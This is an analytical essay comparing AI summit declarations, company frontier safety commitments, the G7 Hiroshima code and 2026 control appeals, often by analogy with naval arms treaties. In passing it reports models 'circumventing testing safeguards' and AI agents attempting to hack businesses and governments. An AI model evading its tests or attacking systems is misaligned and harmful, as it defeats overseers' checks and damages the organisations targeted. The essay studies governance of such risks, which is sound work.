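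India's summit in February 2026 brought the two countries back. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the original 86 countries and two organisations within three days of the declaration's publication on 21 February. A copy of the declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. It includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it must date from those three days.

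The endorsers include the United States, China, Britain and Russia, and pairs of enemies such as Israel and Iran. Of the 28 Bletchley countries, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing. Countries could endorse without taking much part in the summit. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, a DeepLearning.AI article, quotes a participant as saying that "Chinese participation was almost nonexistent", because the dates overlapped with the Chinese New Year.

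The declaration these countries endorsed mostly lists optional projects. They "take note" of a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful applications, a network of scientific institutions and a guide to training workers. The short text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "safety" or "risk". TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) notes that the declaration contains no concrete commitments.

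At the same summit Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government could consistently endorse the declaration because it did not govern anything. The Paris statement had referred to the UN's planned dialogue and scientific panel, the Sustainable Development Goals and the danger of market concentration. The New Delhi text omits all of these and instead includes a promise to respect national sovereignty. The omissions probably made it easier for the United States to return, although India may have had its own reasons for them.

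### The duty to assess dangerous models

The texts cover such different subjects that any judgement of which is weakest overall would partly reflect their topics. They can be compared more narrowly on one question that all of them could have addressed, which is who should find out whether a new model is dangerous.

| Text | States | Wording on the assessment of dangerous models |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 28 | Developers have a strong responsibility to test and evaluate; governments will develop metrics and testing tools |
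| Seoul leaders | 10 | Developers have a particular responsibility; governments support safety institutes |
| Seoul ministers | 27 | Governments will work on shared thresholds for severe risk and on guidelines for testing |
| Paris | 58 | Governments note the voluntary commitments made at the earlier summits |
| New Delhi | 86 | Governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures" |

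The wording weakened as the list of signatories grew, but not steadily. The text signed by 27 states is the most specific, more so than those signed by the 28 at Bletchley and by the ten leaders. The weakening begins with the Paris text, which commends the earlier summits for their work on safety but assigns no one the task of testing and does not mention the thresholds that ministers had promised to work on nine months earlier. The closest the New Delhi declaration comes to assessment is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of tools and benchmarks whose use is voluntary. The declaration does not distinguish a frontier model that might help make a weapon from any other AI system.

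Five texts are far too few to separate the effect of the number of participants from everything else that changed between 2024 and 2026. Drafts of the last two do show when their wording was settled. The Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025) records that EU member states had approved the Paris statement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened. A cover note to the text, the Council's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), mentions only a minor change to the title. For New Delhi, the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains a revised draft from 10 February in which the list of endorsers still has the placeholders "A", "B" and "C". The draft's security clause is identical to the final one, and the changes elsewhere are little more than grammatical corrections.

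So the 86 countries did not bargain the security clause down in New Delhi. However, a host that wants many signatories can write a mild text in advance to avoid refusals, and the "revised" draft may already have reflected objections from several governments. The least willing state could then weaken the terms before the summit. The drafts are consistent with this, but equally consistent with India never having wanted a clause on testing.

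### Other explanations for the weaker wording

Each host chose a subject that suited its interests. Britain has leading AI researchers and wanted to be the centre of safety work. France wanted investment and a larger role for European companies, and India wanted affordable access for countries with little computing power. The names of the summits changed accordingly, from Safety to Action to Impact. Hosts that invite more countries also tend to set softer agendas, since a host that invites poorer countries has to discuss something that matters to them. Part of the agenda's effect may therefore come indirectly from membership.

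The US government also changed. Joe Biden's administration signed at Bletchley and Seoul, and Donald Trump's took office three weeks before the Paris summit. The US therefore went from supporting work on shared thresholds to rejecting global governance, without any change in the size of the group. In terms of the consent argument, an existing member lowered the limit of what it would accept, which would have weakened a small group's text too.

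The change in the American position explains the outcome in New Delhi better than the one in Paris, for which the French agenda is the simpler explanation. The United States did not sign in Paris, so the other 58 states did not need to satisfy it and could have kept the promise on thresholds. They may have softened the text earlier in the hope of an American signature, but if American reluctance had been the main obstacle, some of the stronger language would probably have survived once the United States declined to sign.

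Later events allow a rough check on all these explanations. In September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal to companies and governments, published as the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and Spain. The leaders asked developers for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluations. These five countries had all endorsed the New Delhi declaration seven months earlier, so they would have accepted a stronger text than that declaration.

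The November 2026 meeting in Paris fits the same pattern. The 2025 Paris text, backed by 58 states, assigned no duty to test. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the much smaller group behind the Élysée's 2026 text supported independent assessments covering malicious use and loss of control. A change of host or of US government cannot account for that difference, because Macron was president of France and Trump was president of the United States during both meetings.

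AI systems had also given governments more cause for alarm, so the smaller number of signatories is not the only remaining explanation for the stronger wording. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal refers to recent cases of models "circumventing testing safeguards" and exploiting vulnerabilities. A group of 58 might also have signed something stronger in late 2026 than in early 2025. Support for both appeals has grown since their launch. By the time of a UN meeting on AI safety in Barbados later in November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed the first and 17 states the second, according to the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The first appeal therefore has more signatories than the Bletchley Declaration and stronger wording on testing.

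Strong wording is also easy for governments to endorse when it barely affects their own companies. The leaders of the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, were not among the 22 who called for mandatory testing. For most signatories, the demand applied to other countries' companies. The Finnish and Norwegian appeal therefore asks for more than the New Delhi declaration but requires only slightly more of its signatories.

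### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, alongside AI for Good, an annual UN event on uses of AI (NDTV, *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, 2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the 2028 summit (Hindustan Times, *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*).

The official plans for the 2027 Geneva summit combine the subjects of the earlier summits. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists two priorities, prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. Governments, international organisations, companies, academics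 and civil society are due to take part.

Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* reports that members of every group in the lower house of the Swiss parliament want a narrower focus. They want Switzerland to put extreme risks at the centre and aim for verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent. One of them, Gerhard Andrey, writes in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that the government now recommends accepting their motion after some hesitation. He proposes international rules for extreme risks and independent testing of models, which companies still largely test themselves. Andrey is campaigning for the motion, so his account of the government's growing ambition may be optimistic.

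Switzerland intends to invite mainly the ministers responsible for AI, not heads of state or government. That would make the Geneva summit resemble the ministers' day in Seoul, which produced the most specific wording on dangerous models of any summit so far. But China did not take part in the ministers' work in Seoul, and the US government at the time supported shared thresholds. A text with verifiable duties would require governments to let others check their companies' models. The United States would have to accept that or decline to sign, as it did in Paris.

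## What changes when companies sign?

No shipbuilder signed the Five-Power Treaty, although private yards built many of the ships it limited. Yards built battleships only when a government ordered them, and the finished ships belonged to that government. A state could therefore keep its promise without the yards' consent, by not ordering ships. In the autumn of 1921 Britain ordered four battlecruisers from private yards. It suspended the work within weeks, after Hughes made his proposals, and cancelled the orders in February 1922. The yards lost valuable work as a result.

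The treaty's signatories also agreed that no warship built in their territory for another country would exceed the treaty's limits on size and guns, and that they would tell one another about such orders. The yards had to obey the laws of those governments, so signatures from the yards would have added nothing.

Shipbuilders still had an interest in the outcome. Three American companies paid a publicist, William Shearer, to attend the 1927 Geneva conference, where he campaigned against an agreement. His role became public in 1929, when he sued them for more money and the US Senate investigated. The conference failed, but the dispute over cruisers was serious enough to explain that without him.

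AI developers mostly pay for their own models and decide when to train and release them. A government that wants to limit a frontier model usually did not order it and so cannot cancel it. Instead, it has to pass a law or persuade the developer to agree. Laws can be slow to take effect. The EU gave its AI Act final approval on 21 May 2024, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. Companies can make commitments sooner, even if their own governments have not signed anything.

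### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on the day the EU approved its AI law. More had joined by 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, according to the update note on the official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

| Country | Signatories in May 2024 | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
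| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| China | Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| France | Mistral AI | |

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Cohere among the European companies, but it is Canadian.

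The signatories included the leading American developers of the time but much less of the Chinese industry, because Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek did not sign. Zhipu did sign, so the companies' text had a Chinese signatory, while neither of the two government texts at the same summit was signed by China.

"Company" is a loose description of some signatories. The government of Abu Dhabi funds the Technology Innovation Institute, so its signature was close to a promise by a state. Microsoft had hired Inflection AI's founders and most of its staff two months before Inflection signed, and by then Inflection had largely stopped competing at the frontier. A developer can lose its researchers in a week, much faster than a state that signs a treaty would normally lose its navy.

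The companies made four main promises:

- to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training
- to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it
- to publish a safety framework, explaining how they would meet the commitments, by the Paris summit
- not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds

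The last of these goes well beyond transparency. Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* describes it as a promise not to develop or deploy models if their risks cannot be mitigated. Taken literally, it could require a company to abandon a product after spending hundreds of millions of dollars on it.

The companies had to set their own thresholds, publish them by a deadline and stop if they could not stay below them. No government accepted anything comparable that week. The ministers had only an ambition to develop shared thresholds, according to *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a briefing by the law firm Freshfields.

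On paper, the companies' text was therefore deeper than the ministers'. But each company would choose its own thresholds. The text encouraged companies to consult outsiders, including their home governments where appropriate, though it gave no one else a veto. It was as if each navy at Washington had promised to stay below a tonnage ceiling it would choose for itself nine months later. A company could comply by setting its thresholds so high that none of its planned models would reach them. The ministers' thresholds would have been shared, and shared thresholds are harder to agree on but leave companies less room to do this.

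Because the science was developing, the commitments also let a company change its approach as long as it said so publicly and gave its reasons. The commitments were voluntary. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory ones, and the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

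### How many companies published a framework

There was already some reason to doubt that the companies would keep their commitments. At Bletchley, four major developers had agreed to let governments test new models before release. Computer Weekly cites an April 2024 Politico report that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. By the end of the year, however, the British institute and its American counterpart had tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

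The promise to publish a framework is the easiest of the Seoul commitments to check, because a company either has published one or has not. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a month after the deadline. The share of signatories that kept the promise varies slightly depending on which signatories are counted.

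| Group | Signatories | Published | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original signatories | 16 | 10 | 63% |
| Later signatories | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| All | 20 | 12 | 60% |

The six original signatories without a framework were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the later signatories, Magic and Nvidia had published one, but 01.AI and MiniMax had not. The three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, had therefore all missed the deadline. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made separate safety commitments through a Chinese industry association, but these do not count towards the Seoul total.

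The count includes xAI, even though its document was a draft that applied only to future models. The company said it would finish the document within three months but took about six. Excluding xAI, nine of the original sixteen companies had met the deadline.

These figures measure compliance rather than depth. Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind four days before the Seoul announcement, so the duty to publish required nothing new of them. Better evidence of an effect comes from the other seven original signatories that published. Several of them, including Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon, published in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the Paris summit. It is hard to see why they would all have chosen those days without the deadline. The commitments probably got some companies to write down limits they would otherwise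 have left unwritten, at least for a while.

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues still found twelve frameworks to assess for *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each one against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where accidents can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve would have scored only 52%. One of the most common gaps was not saying what level of capability would make the company pause development.

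A company can score low without having broken its promise, because the Seoul text commits companies to much less than the 65 criteria cover. But the missing pause levels matter more than most of the other gaps. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a company has reached the point at which it promised to stop, whereas a naval attaché could at least compare a ship's displacement with the 35,000-ton limit.

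Some of the promises have since become legally binding. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer can still rewrite its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

### Anthropic's change to its pause pledge

The first version of Anthropic's framework, the 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

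Anthropic had a serious argument for the change. If one careful developer stops and its rivals continue, less careful companies may develop the same dangerous capabilities almost as soon. This is Barrett's free-riding problem again. The new version also added duties, including regular reports on the risks of the company's models and a public roadmap for its safety work. Someone who never believed Anthropic would pause alone might think the exchange worthwhile.

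A pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company. If the company can withdraw the pledge once that harm becomes likely, other companies and governments cannot safely rely on it. The new rule would also work poorly if every company adopted it. At most one company at a time can have a significant lead over all its competitors, so at most one would have to pause, and in a close race none would.

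Companies could agree to pause together, but competitors that jointly hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. The governments at the Washington Naval Conference faced no such risk. Each could accept a limit on condition that its rivals did the same, and all the limits took effect on the same day.

The naval treaties also had exits, but they were slower and more visible than Anthropic's, which required no notice. A party that used the escalator clause had to notify the others, and a party leaving the Washington treaty had to give two years' notice, so the other powers had time to plan.

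Whether version 3 breaks the Seoul commitments is debatable. Signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot keep below their thresholds, with no exception for a company that is behind its rivals. On that reading, continuing because a competitor is close would be a breach. But the commitments also let companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, as Anthropic did. Both readings are reasonable, and the commitments provide no body that could choose between them.

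Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its limits depend on what its rivals do. Its framework of April 2025 has a provision close to an escalator clause, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such change publicly and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

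### The White House accord

The US government refused to sign the Paris summit statement in 2025, but on 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a domestic agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

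The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", as NDTV Profit reported the same day.

An outside auditor could still make a real difference, because companies have mostly judged their own compliance with their safety frameworks. How much difference depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and whether the findings are published. Financial audits are useful largely because the law defines what accounts must contain and punishes false ones. AI auditors have no equally settled standard, so they may be able to confirm only that a company followed its own rules.

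The accord has only six signatories, all American, but it is less demanding than the Seoul commitments, which had sixteen signatories from six countries. It deals mainly with how companies supervise themselves, whereas the Seoul text includes a promise not to build certain models. The host's preferences explain this difference better than group size does, since Trump had rejected guardrails on AI only weeks before, and a smaller group would be expected to agree to more.

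### The Paris Declaration

Six weeks later Macron obtained signatures from governments and companies on a single text. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* and other early press reports counted six governments. The Government of the Netherlands named nine the next day, along with nine companies:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
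- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia

Nine companies signed, but the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports that executives from seven companies attended the discussion, in person or by video. At least two companies therefore signed without one of their executives there.

The Paris declaration was unusual because heads of government and chief executives signed the same document. ABC Color also repeats the French presidency's claim that it was the first to bring together company commitments for a coordinated international response. That claim is generous, since sixteen companies from six countries had made commitments in Seoul two years earlier, and the Paris text cites them as groundwork.

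The wording of the duties varies a good deal in strength, as the Dutch government's copy shows:

| Subject | Who | What they undertake |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers | Commit to build mechanisms for stopping models within their control |
| Disclosure | Developers | Commit to disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks |
| Outside evaluation | Developers | Commit to support it where appropriate and in line with existing practice |
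| Evaluation results | All | Agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format |
| Serious incidents | All | Recognise the value of stronger reporting, and of exploring a cooperation mechanism |
| Whistleblowers | Governments | Commit to offer secure and confidential channels |
| Large-scale damage | Governments | Recognise the need for laws that clarify who is responsible |

The declaration's firmest duty on developers is the shutdown duty. It covers training and internal use as well as released products, which matters because a model can cause harm before any customer has access to it. BetaKit notes that AI agents had by then tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. But the declaration requires developers only to have a means of stopping a model and does not specify when they must use it. The Seoul commitments had the opposite weakness, since they specified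 when a company must stop, at its own threshold, but not how.

The phrase "within their control" also limits the duty. Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of some of their models. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot switch it off. Developers acknowledge the related risk that users will remove a model's safeguards and agree that it is important to address, but they do not promise any specific action.

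The heading on incident reporting describes governments, researchers and developers as "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the paragraphs below it set no deadline for reporting an incident, name no body to receive the reports, and leave open whether a new mechanism would help at all. Even the weak naval treaty of 1936 required advance notice of new ships.

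Another potentially demanding clause commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This adds a public promise to an existing legal duty where a national authority has strict standards, but requires nothing where it has none. Libnanews reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. For OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, the most important national authority is the United States, which did not sign.

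Critics noted that signatories would face few consequences for doing nothing. Libnanews points out that the French communiqué set no timetable or sanctions. Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement, and adds that it sets no shared limits on risk.

Who did not sign matters at least as much as the wording. Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed, nor did any Chinese developer. Among the American companies, only some of those that had signed in Seoul or at the White House signed in Paris.

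| Developer | Seoul commitments | White House accord | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Joined later | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Zhipu | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No | No |

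Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three texts. The Paris Declaration had more company signatories than the White House accord but included fewer frontier developers, because Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models, and Synthesia and Black Forest Labs specialise in video and images. The burden of complying with the terms probably doesn't fully explain why Google and Meta did not sign. Both had already published safety frameworks, and the clause on outside evaluation is loose enough to allow existing practice. They may have been reluctant to sign a foreign government's text that their own government had not signed, though Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did.

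By the Barbados meeting later in November, 17 governments had signed. Most new signatories could add little to the declaration's coverage, since few countries have a frontier developer. But they can still set conditions for selling frontier models to their citizens. This gives them some influence, whereas in 1922 states that built no battleships could do nothing about the size of other countries' ships.

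## What have small groups of governments agreed on AI?

The G7 published a code of conduct for AI companies in October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The companies that made commitments in Seoul in 2024 already had this intergovernmental code to follow. If small groups of allies can agree on stronger terms than large mixed groups, the G7 should be among the best examples, because it consists of the United States and six of its allies, and China is not a member.

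### The Hiroshima Process

G7 leaders asked for the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. Its purpose was to discuss the opportunities and risks of generative AI, according to the *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Action Plan 2026* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. On 30 October, the leaders announced eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct.

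Neither the G7's guiding principles nor its code of conduct places duties on states. The principles are for organisations that develop, deploy or use advanced AI systems, according to the National Law Review's *G7 leaders agree guiding principles and code conduct artificial intelligence* (2023). The code is for developers only. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* describes it as "voluntary guidance". Companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups can endorse it, according to the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023).

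The code has eleven actions, which CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by an American research group, gives in short form. They fall into four groups:

- find and reduce risks during development, and watch for vulnerabilities after release
- report publicly, share information with others, and adopt a policy for managing risk
- secure the models, label AI-generated content, and protect the data that goes into training
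- support safety research, technical standards and work on global challenges

The Hiroshima Process code lists chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves among the risks that developers should consider. It recommends both internal and outside testing. However, it sets no level of risk at which a developer should stop, and developers can decide how much effort a given risk deserves. AGORA's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policies, summarises the code as prohibiting applications that undermine democratic values or human rights. That summary is too strong, because the code is voluntary and says only that developers "should not" build such systems.

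All seven G7 members and the EU also joined the Bletchley Declaration in the same week. The G7 code has much more detail on testing, reporting and labelling than the declaration by 28 states, as expected from the trade-off. But the detail concerns what companies should do, and the governments themselves promised little in either text. In a statement archived by the US government (GovInfo, 2023), the G7 leaders welcomed the principles and the code and promised to keep both up to date.

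### From seven countries to 66

In December 2023 the G7's digital ministers endorsed a wider framework that included both texts. Habuka and Socol de la Osa call it a promising signal of international alignment in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Japan then looked for supporters outside the G7. On 2 May 2024 its prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at an OECD meeting. He presented it as a framework for like-minded nations (Nordot, 2024).

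About fifty countries and regions joined the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group at the start, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. By October 2025, the group had 58 members and 26 partner organisations, mainly companies and international bodies, according to the ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025). By March 2026, it had 66 countries and regions and 38 partners.

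A country only has to support the "spirit" of the process to join, and need not promise to apply the code at home. The group's plan for 2026 consists of voluntary actions, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2026). The term "like-minded" has also come to cover governments with very different political systems. Viet Nam, a one-party state, joined in December 2024, although the G7 leaders had based their statement partly on democratic values.

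Members seem to value the meetings mostly as a chance to compare experiences. At the second meeting, held in Tokyo in March 2026, Norway's state secretary Marte Ingul praised Japan's foresight in bringing countries together (Ingul, 2026, in *Expectations for the Hiroshima AI Process*). According to Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications (2026), the country's minister described its adoption of AI.

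The newcomers cannot have weakened the code, because the G7 had finished it before they joined. It remained voluntary as the group grew from seven countries to 66. The founders' standard was loose enough for almost any government to meet on the day it joined, so Japan's approach only resembles the strategy of starting small and admitting others later.

### Company reports to the OECD

To test the code's effect on companies, the G7 finished a reporting framework in December 2024, which the OECD launched in February 2025. The Japanese ministry's *News & Updates* describes it as a way to check whether organisations that voluntarily commit to the code comply with it.

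An organisation fills in a questionnaire and the OECD publishes the answers. The questions cover seven subjects:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and securing information
- reporting publicly on AI systems
- internal governance and handling of incidents
- labelling AI-generated content
- safety research
- benefits to people and the world

Nineteen organisations published reports in the first round in 2025. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, as did several large Japanese companies, but Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers did not. Although 66 countries and regions now support the process, its coverage depends more on which companies report, because most of the 66 have no frontier developer. The four American companies that reported are leading developers and make up a substantial part of the frontier.

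The OECD analysed the first reports in 2025. It found that organisations used a range of methods to evaluate risks, but that tools for labelling AI-generated content were mostly limited to some of the larger firms. The framework checks compliance only in a loose sense, because organisations report on themselves and there is no auditor or pass mark. A report can show that a company says it has a policy on dangerous capabilities, but not that the policy works or that staff follow it.

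A second version of the framework followed in 2026, with a simpler format to help smaller firms take part. This is a small example of the trade-off between depth and participation. If the new format omits a question that a frontier developer would rather not answer, extra reports from small firms will not make up for the omission.

### Why seven allies chose voluntary terms

The G7 members were already writing different rules at home. VentureBeat's *To promote safe, secure, trustworthy AI, G7 introduces voluntary code of conduct* noted that on the day the G7 announced the code, President Biden signed an executive order on AI and the EU was finishing its AI Act. The EU wanted a law with fines. Biden's order relied on powers the president already had, whereas a treaty would have needed a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. Japan and Britain preferred guidance to new legislation. A binding G7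 text would have forced some members to copy the EU, or the EU to accept less than its own law required. The voluntary code avoided that choice and lets each jurisdiction carry out the actions in its own way.

The G7 governments also had little to trade. At Washington in 1922, the United States scrapped ships because Britain and Japan scrapped theirs. In AI, the United States is home to most of the G7's frontier developers. Canada has Cohere and France has Mistral, while Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. A binding limit on frontier models would have fallen mainly on American companies, and the other six members had no comparable restraint to offer in return.

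This outcome counts against the idea that AI texts are weak mainly because many members have to agree on them. The code could hardly have been less binding if all 66 members of the Friends Group had drafted it together. But the outcome doesn't refute the argument about consent, since a group of seven can easily contain one reluctant member. In a simple model where each member's limit is random, an agreement among seven states and the EU would have an expected depth of only 0.11.

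The EU is a better test, because its 27 members agreed on more than the G7's seven did. Its AI Act places legal duties on the same developers, with fines for breaking them. France, Germany and Italy belong to both groups, and they accepted through the EU what they did not obtain through the G7. Institutions explain this difference far better than the number of members does, because the EU has a legislature that decides by majority and courts that enforce its laws. Its members had to consent too, but they did so earlier, when they ratified the treaties that gave the EU those powers.

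### Evian and access to American models

When the G7 met at Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, its members were worried about what the newest AI models could do. Experts feared that criminals might break into banks using a model such as Anthropic's Mythos, which is very good at finding flaws in software. According to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. They did not set any new limits on developers.

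They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. This could be a stronger basis for a small group than shared restraint, because outsiders can free-ride on other countries' efforts to make AI safer, but the United States can refuse them access to its models. If access depended on good behaviour, countries would have a reason to join and follow the rules. The United States already leads one exclusive group, Pax Silica, which deals with the AI supply chain.

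Access would give the United States influence over its partners but would not oblige it to restrain its own companies. The scheme was only under discussion at Evian, so it is unknown what partners would have to do in return.

### Testing models together

Some small groups have worked on a narrower technical problem instead of deciding what each member must do. In November 2024, nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, following the statement of intent that leaders had signed in Seoul. The nine were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

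The institutes test models together and compare their methods. One joint exercise covered ten languages, including Swahili, Malay and Telugu, and another covered AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. A more varied membership made this work better. Kenya adds no frontier developer to the group, but a model's safeguards may work less well in Swahili than in English, and a group without Swahili speakers would find that harder to notice.

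The members can cooperate easily partly because membership requires little. It doesn't give an institute the right to test a company's model or oblige a government to act on the results. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year. The new name may reflect a change in political preferences, but it is also a fair description of what the members do.

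### The Call for Control

The appeal that Finland and Norway launched on 21 September 2026 came from a more varied group than the G7. At the launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed it, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). There were more leaders than countries because Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and its prime minister both signed, as did the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Some reports of "22 countries" may have confused leaders with countries.

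The signatories included Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Of the G7 countries, only Canada and Germany signed at the launch. The Dutch government's list of signatories to the Paris Declaration in November includes France, Japan and the United Kingdom, so their absence from the launch signatories doesn't mean that they opposed testing.

The text published by the President of the Republic of Finland calls for testing and independent evaluation by companies. It also calls on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents, and on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and bring states together when models reach certain levels of capability.

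Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Stubb also favoured something like the agency, within the UN, but he left its form open to avoid putting off governments sceptical of the UN. He wanted the United States and China to join eventually, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). The organisers also adjusted the terms to suit states that had not yet signed, by deciding not to ask for a pause or slowdown in AI development.

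The appeal demands that companies develop safety protocols that include "mandatory" testing before release. But only a government can make testing mandatory for an unwilling company, and no signatory undertook to pass a law requiring it. Hindustan Times pointed out that the appeal is not binding and does not define any of the capability levels it mentions.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, objected in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws against AI companies and hold developers liable. His objection is strongest for the EU's members and the Commission, which have such a law. Kenya and Moldova have far less power over American developers, and an international institution might be their only way to get information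 about dangerous models.

Støre did not want to rely on the UN alone. He thought the G7 and G20 could have more focused discussions, and hoped Britain would take up the subject when it led the G20. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, has since said he intends to make AI a priority of the British presidency in 2027, according to Libnanews.

### The United States and China

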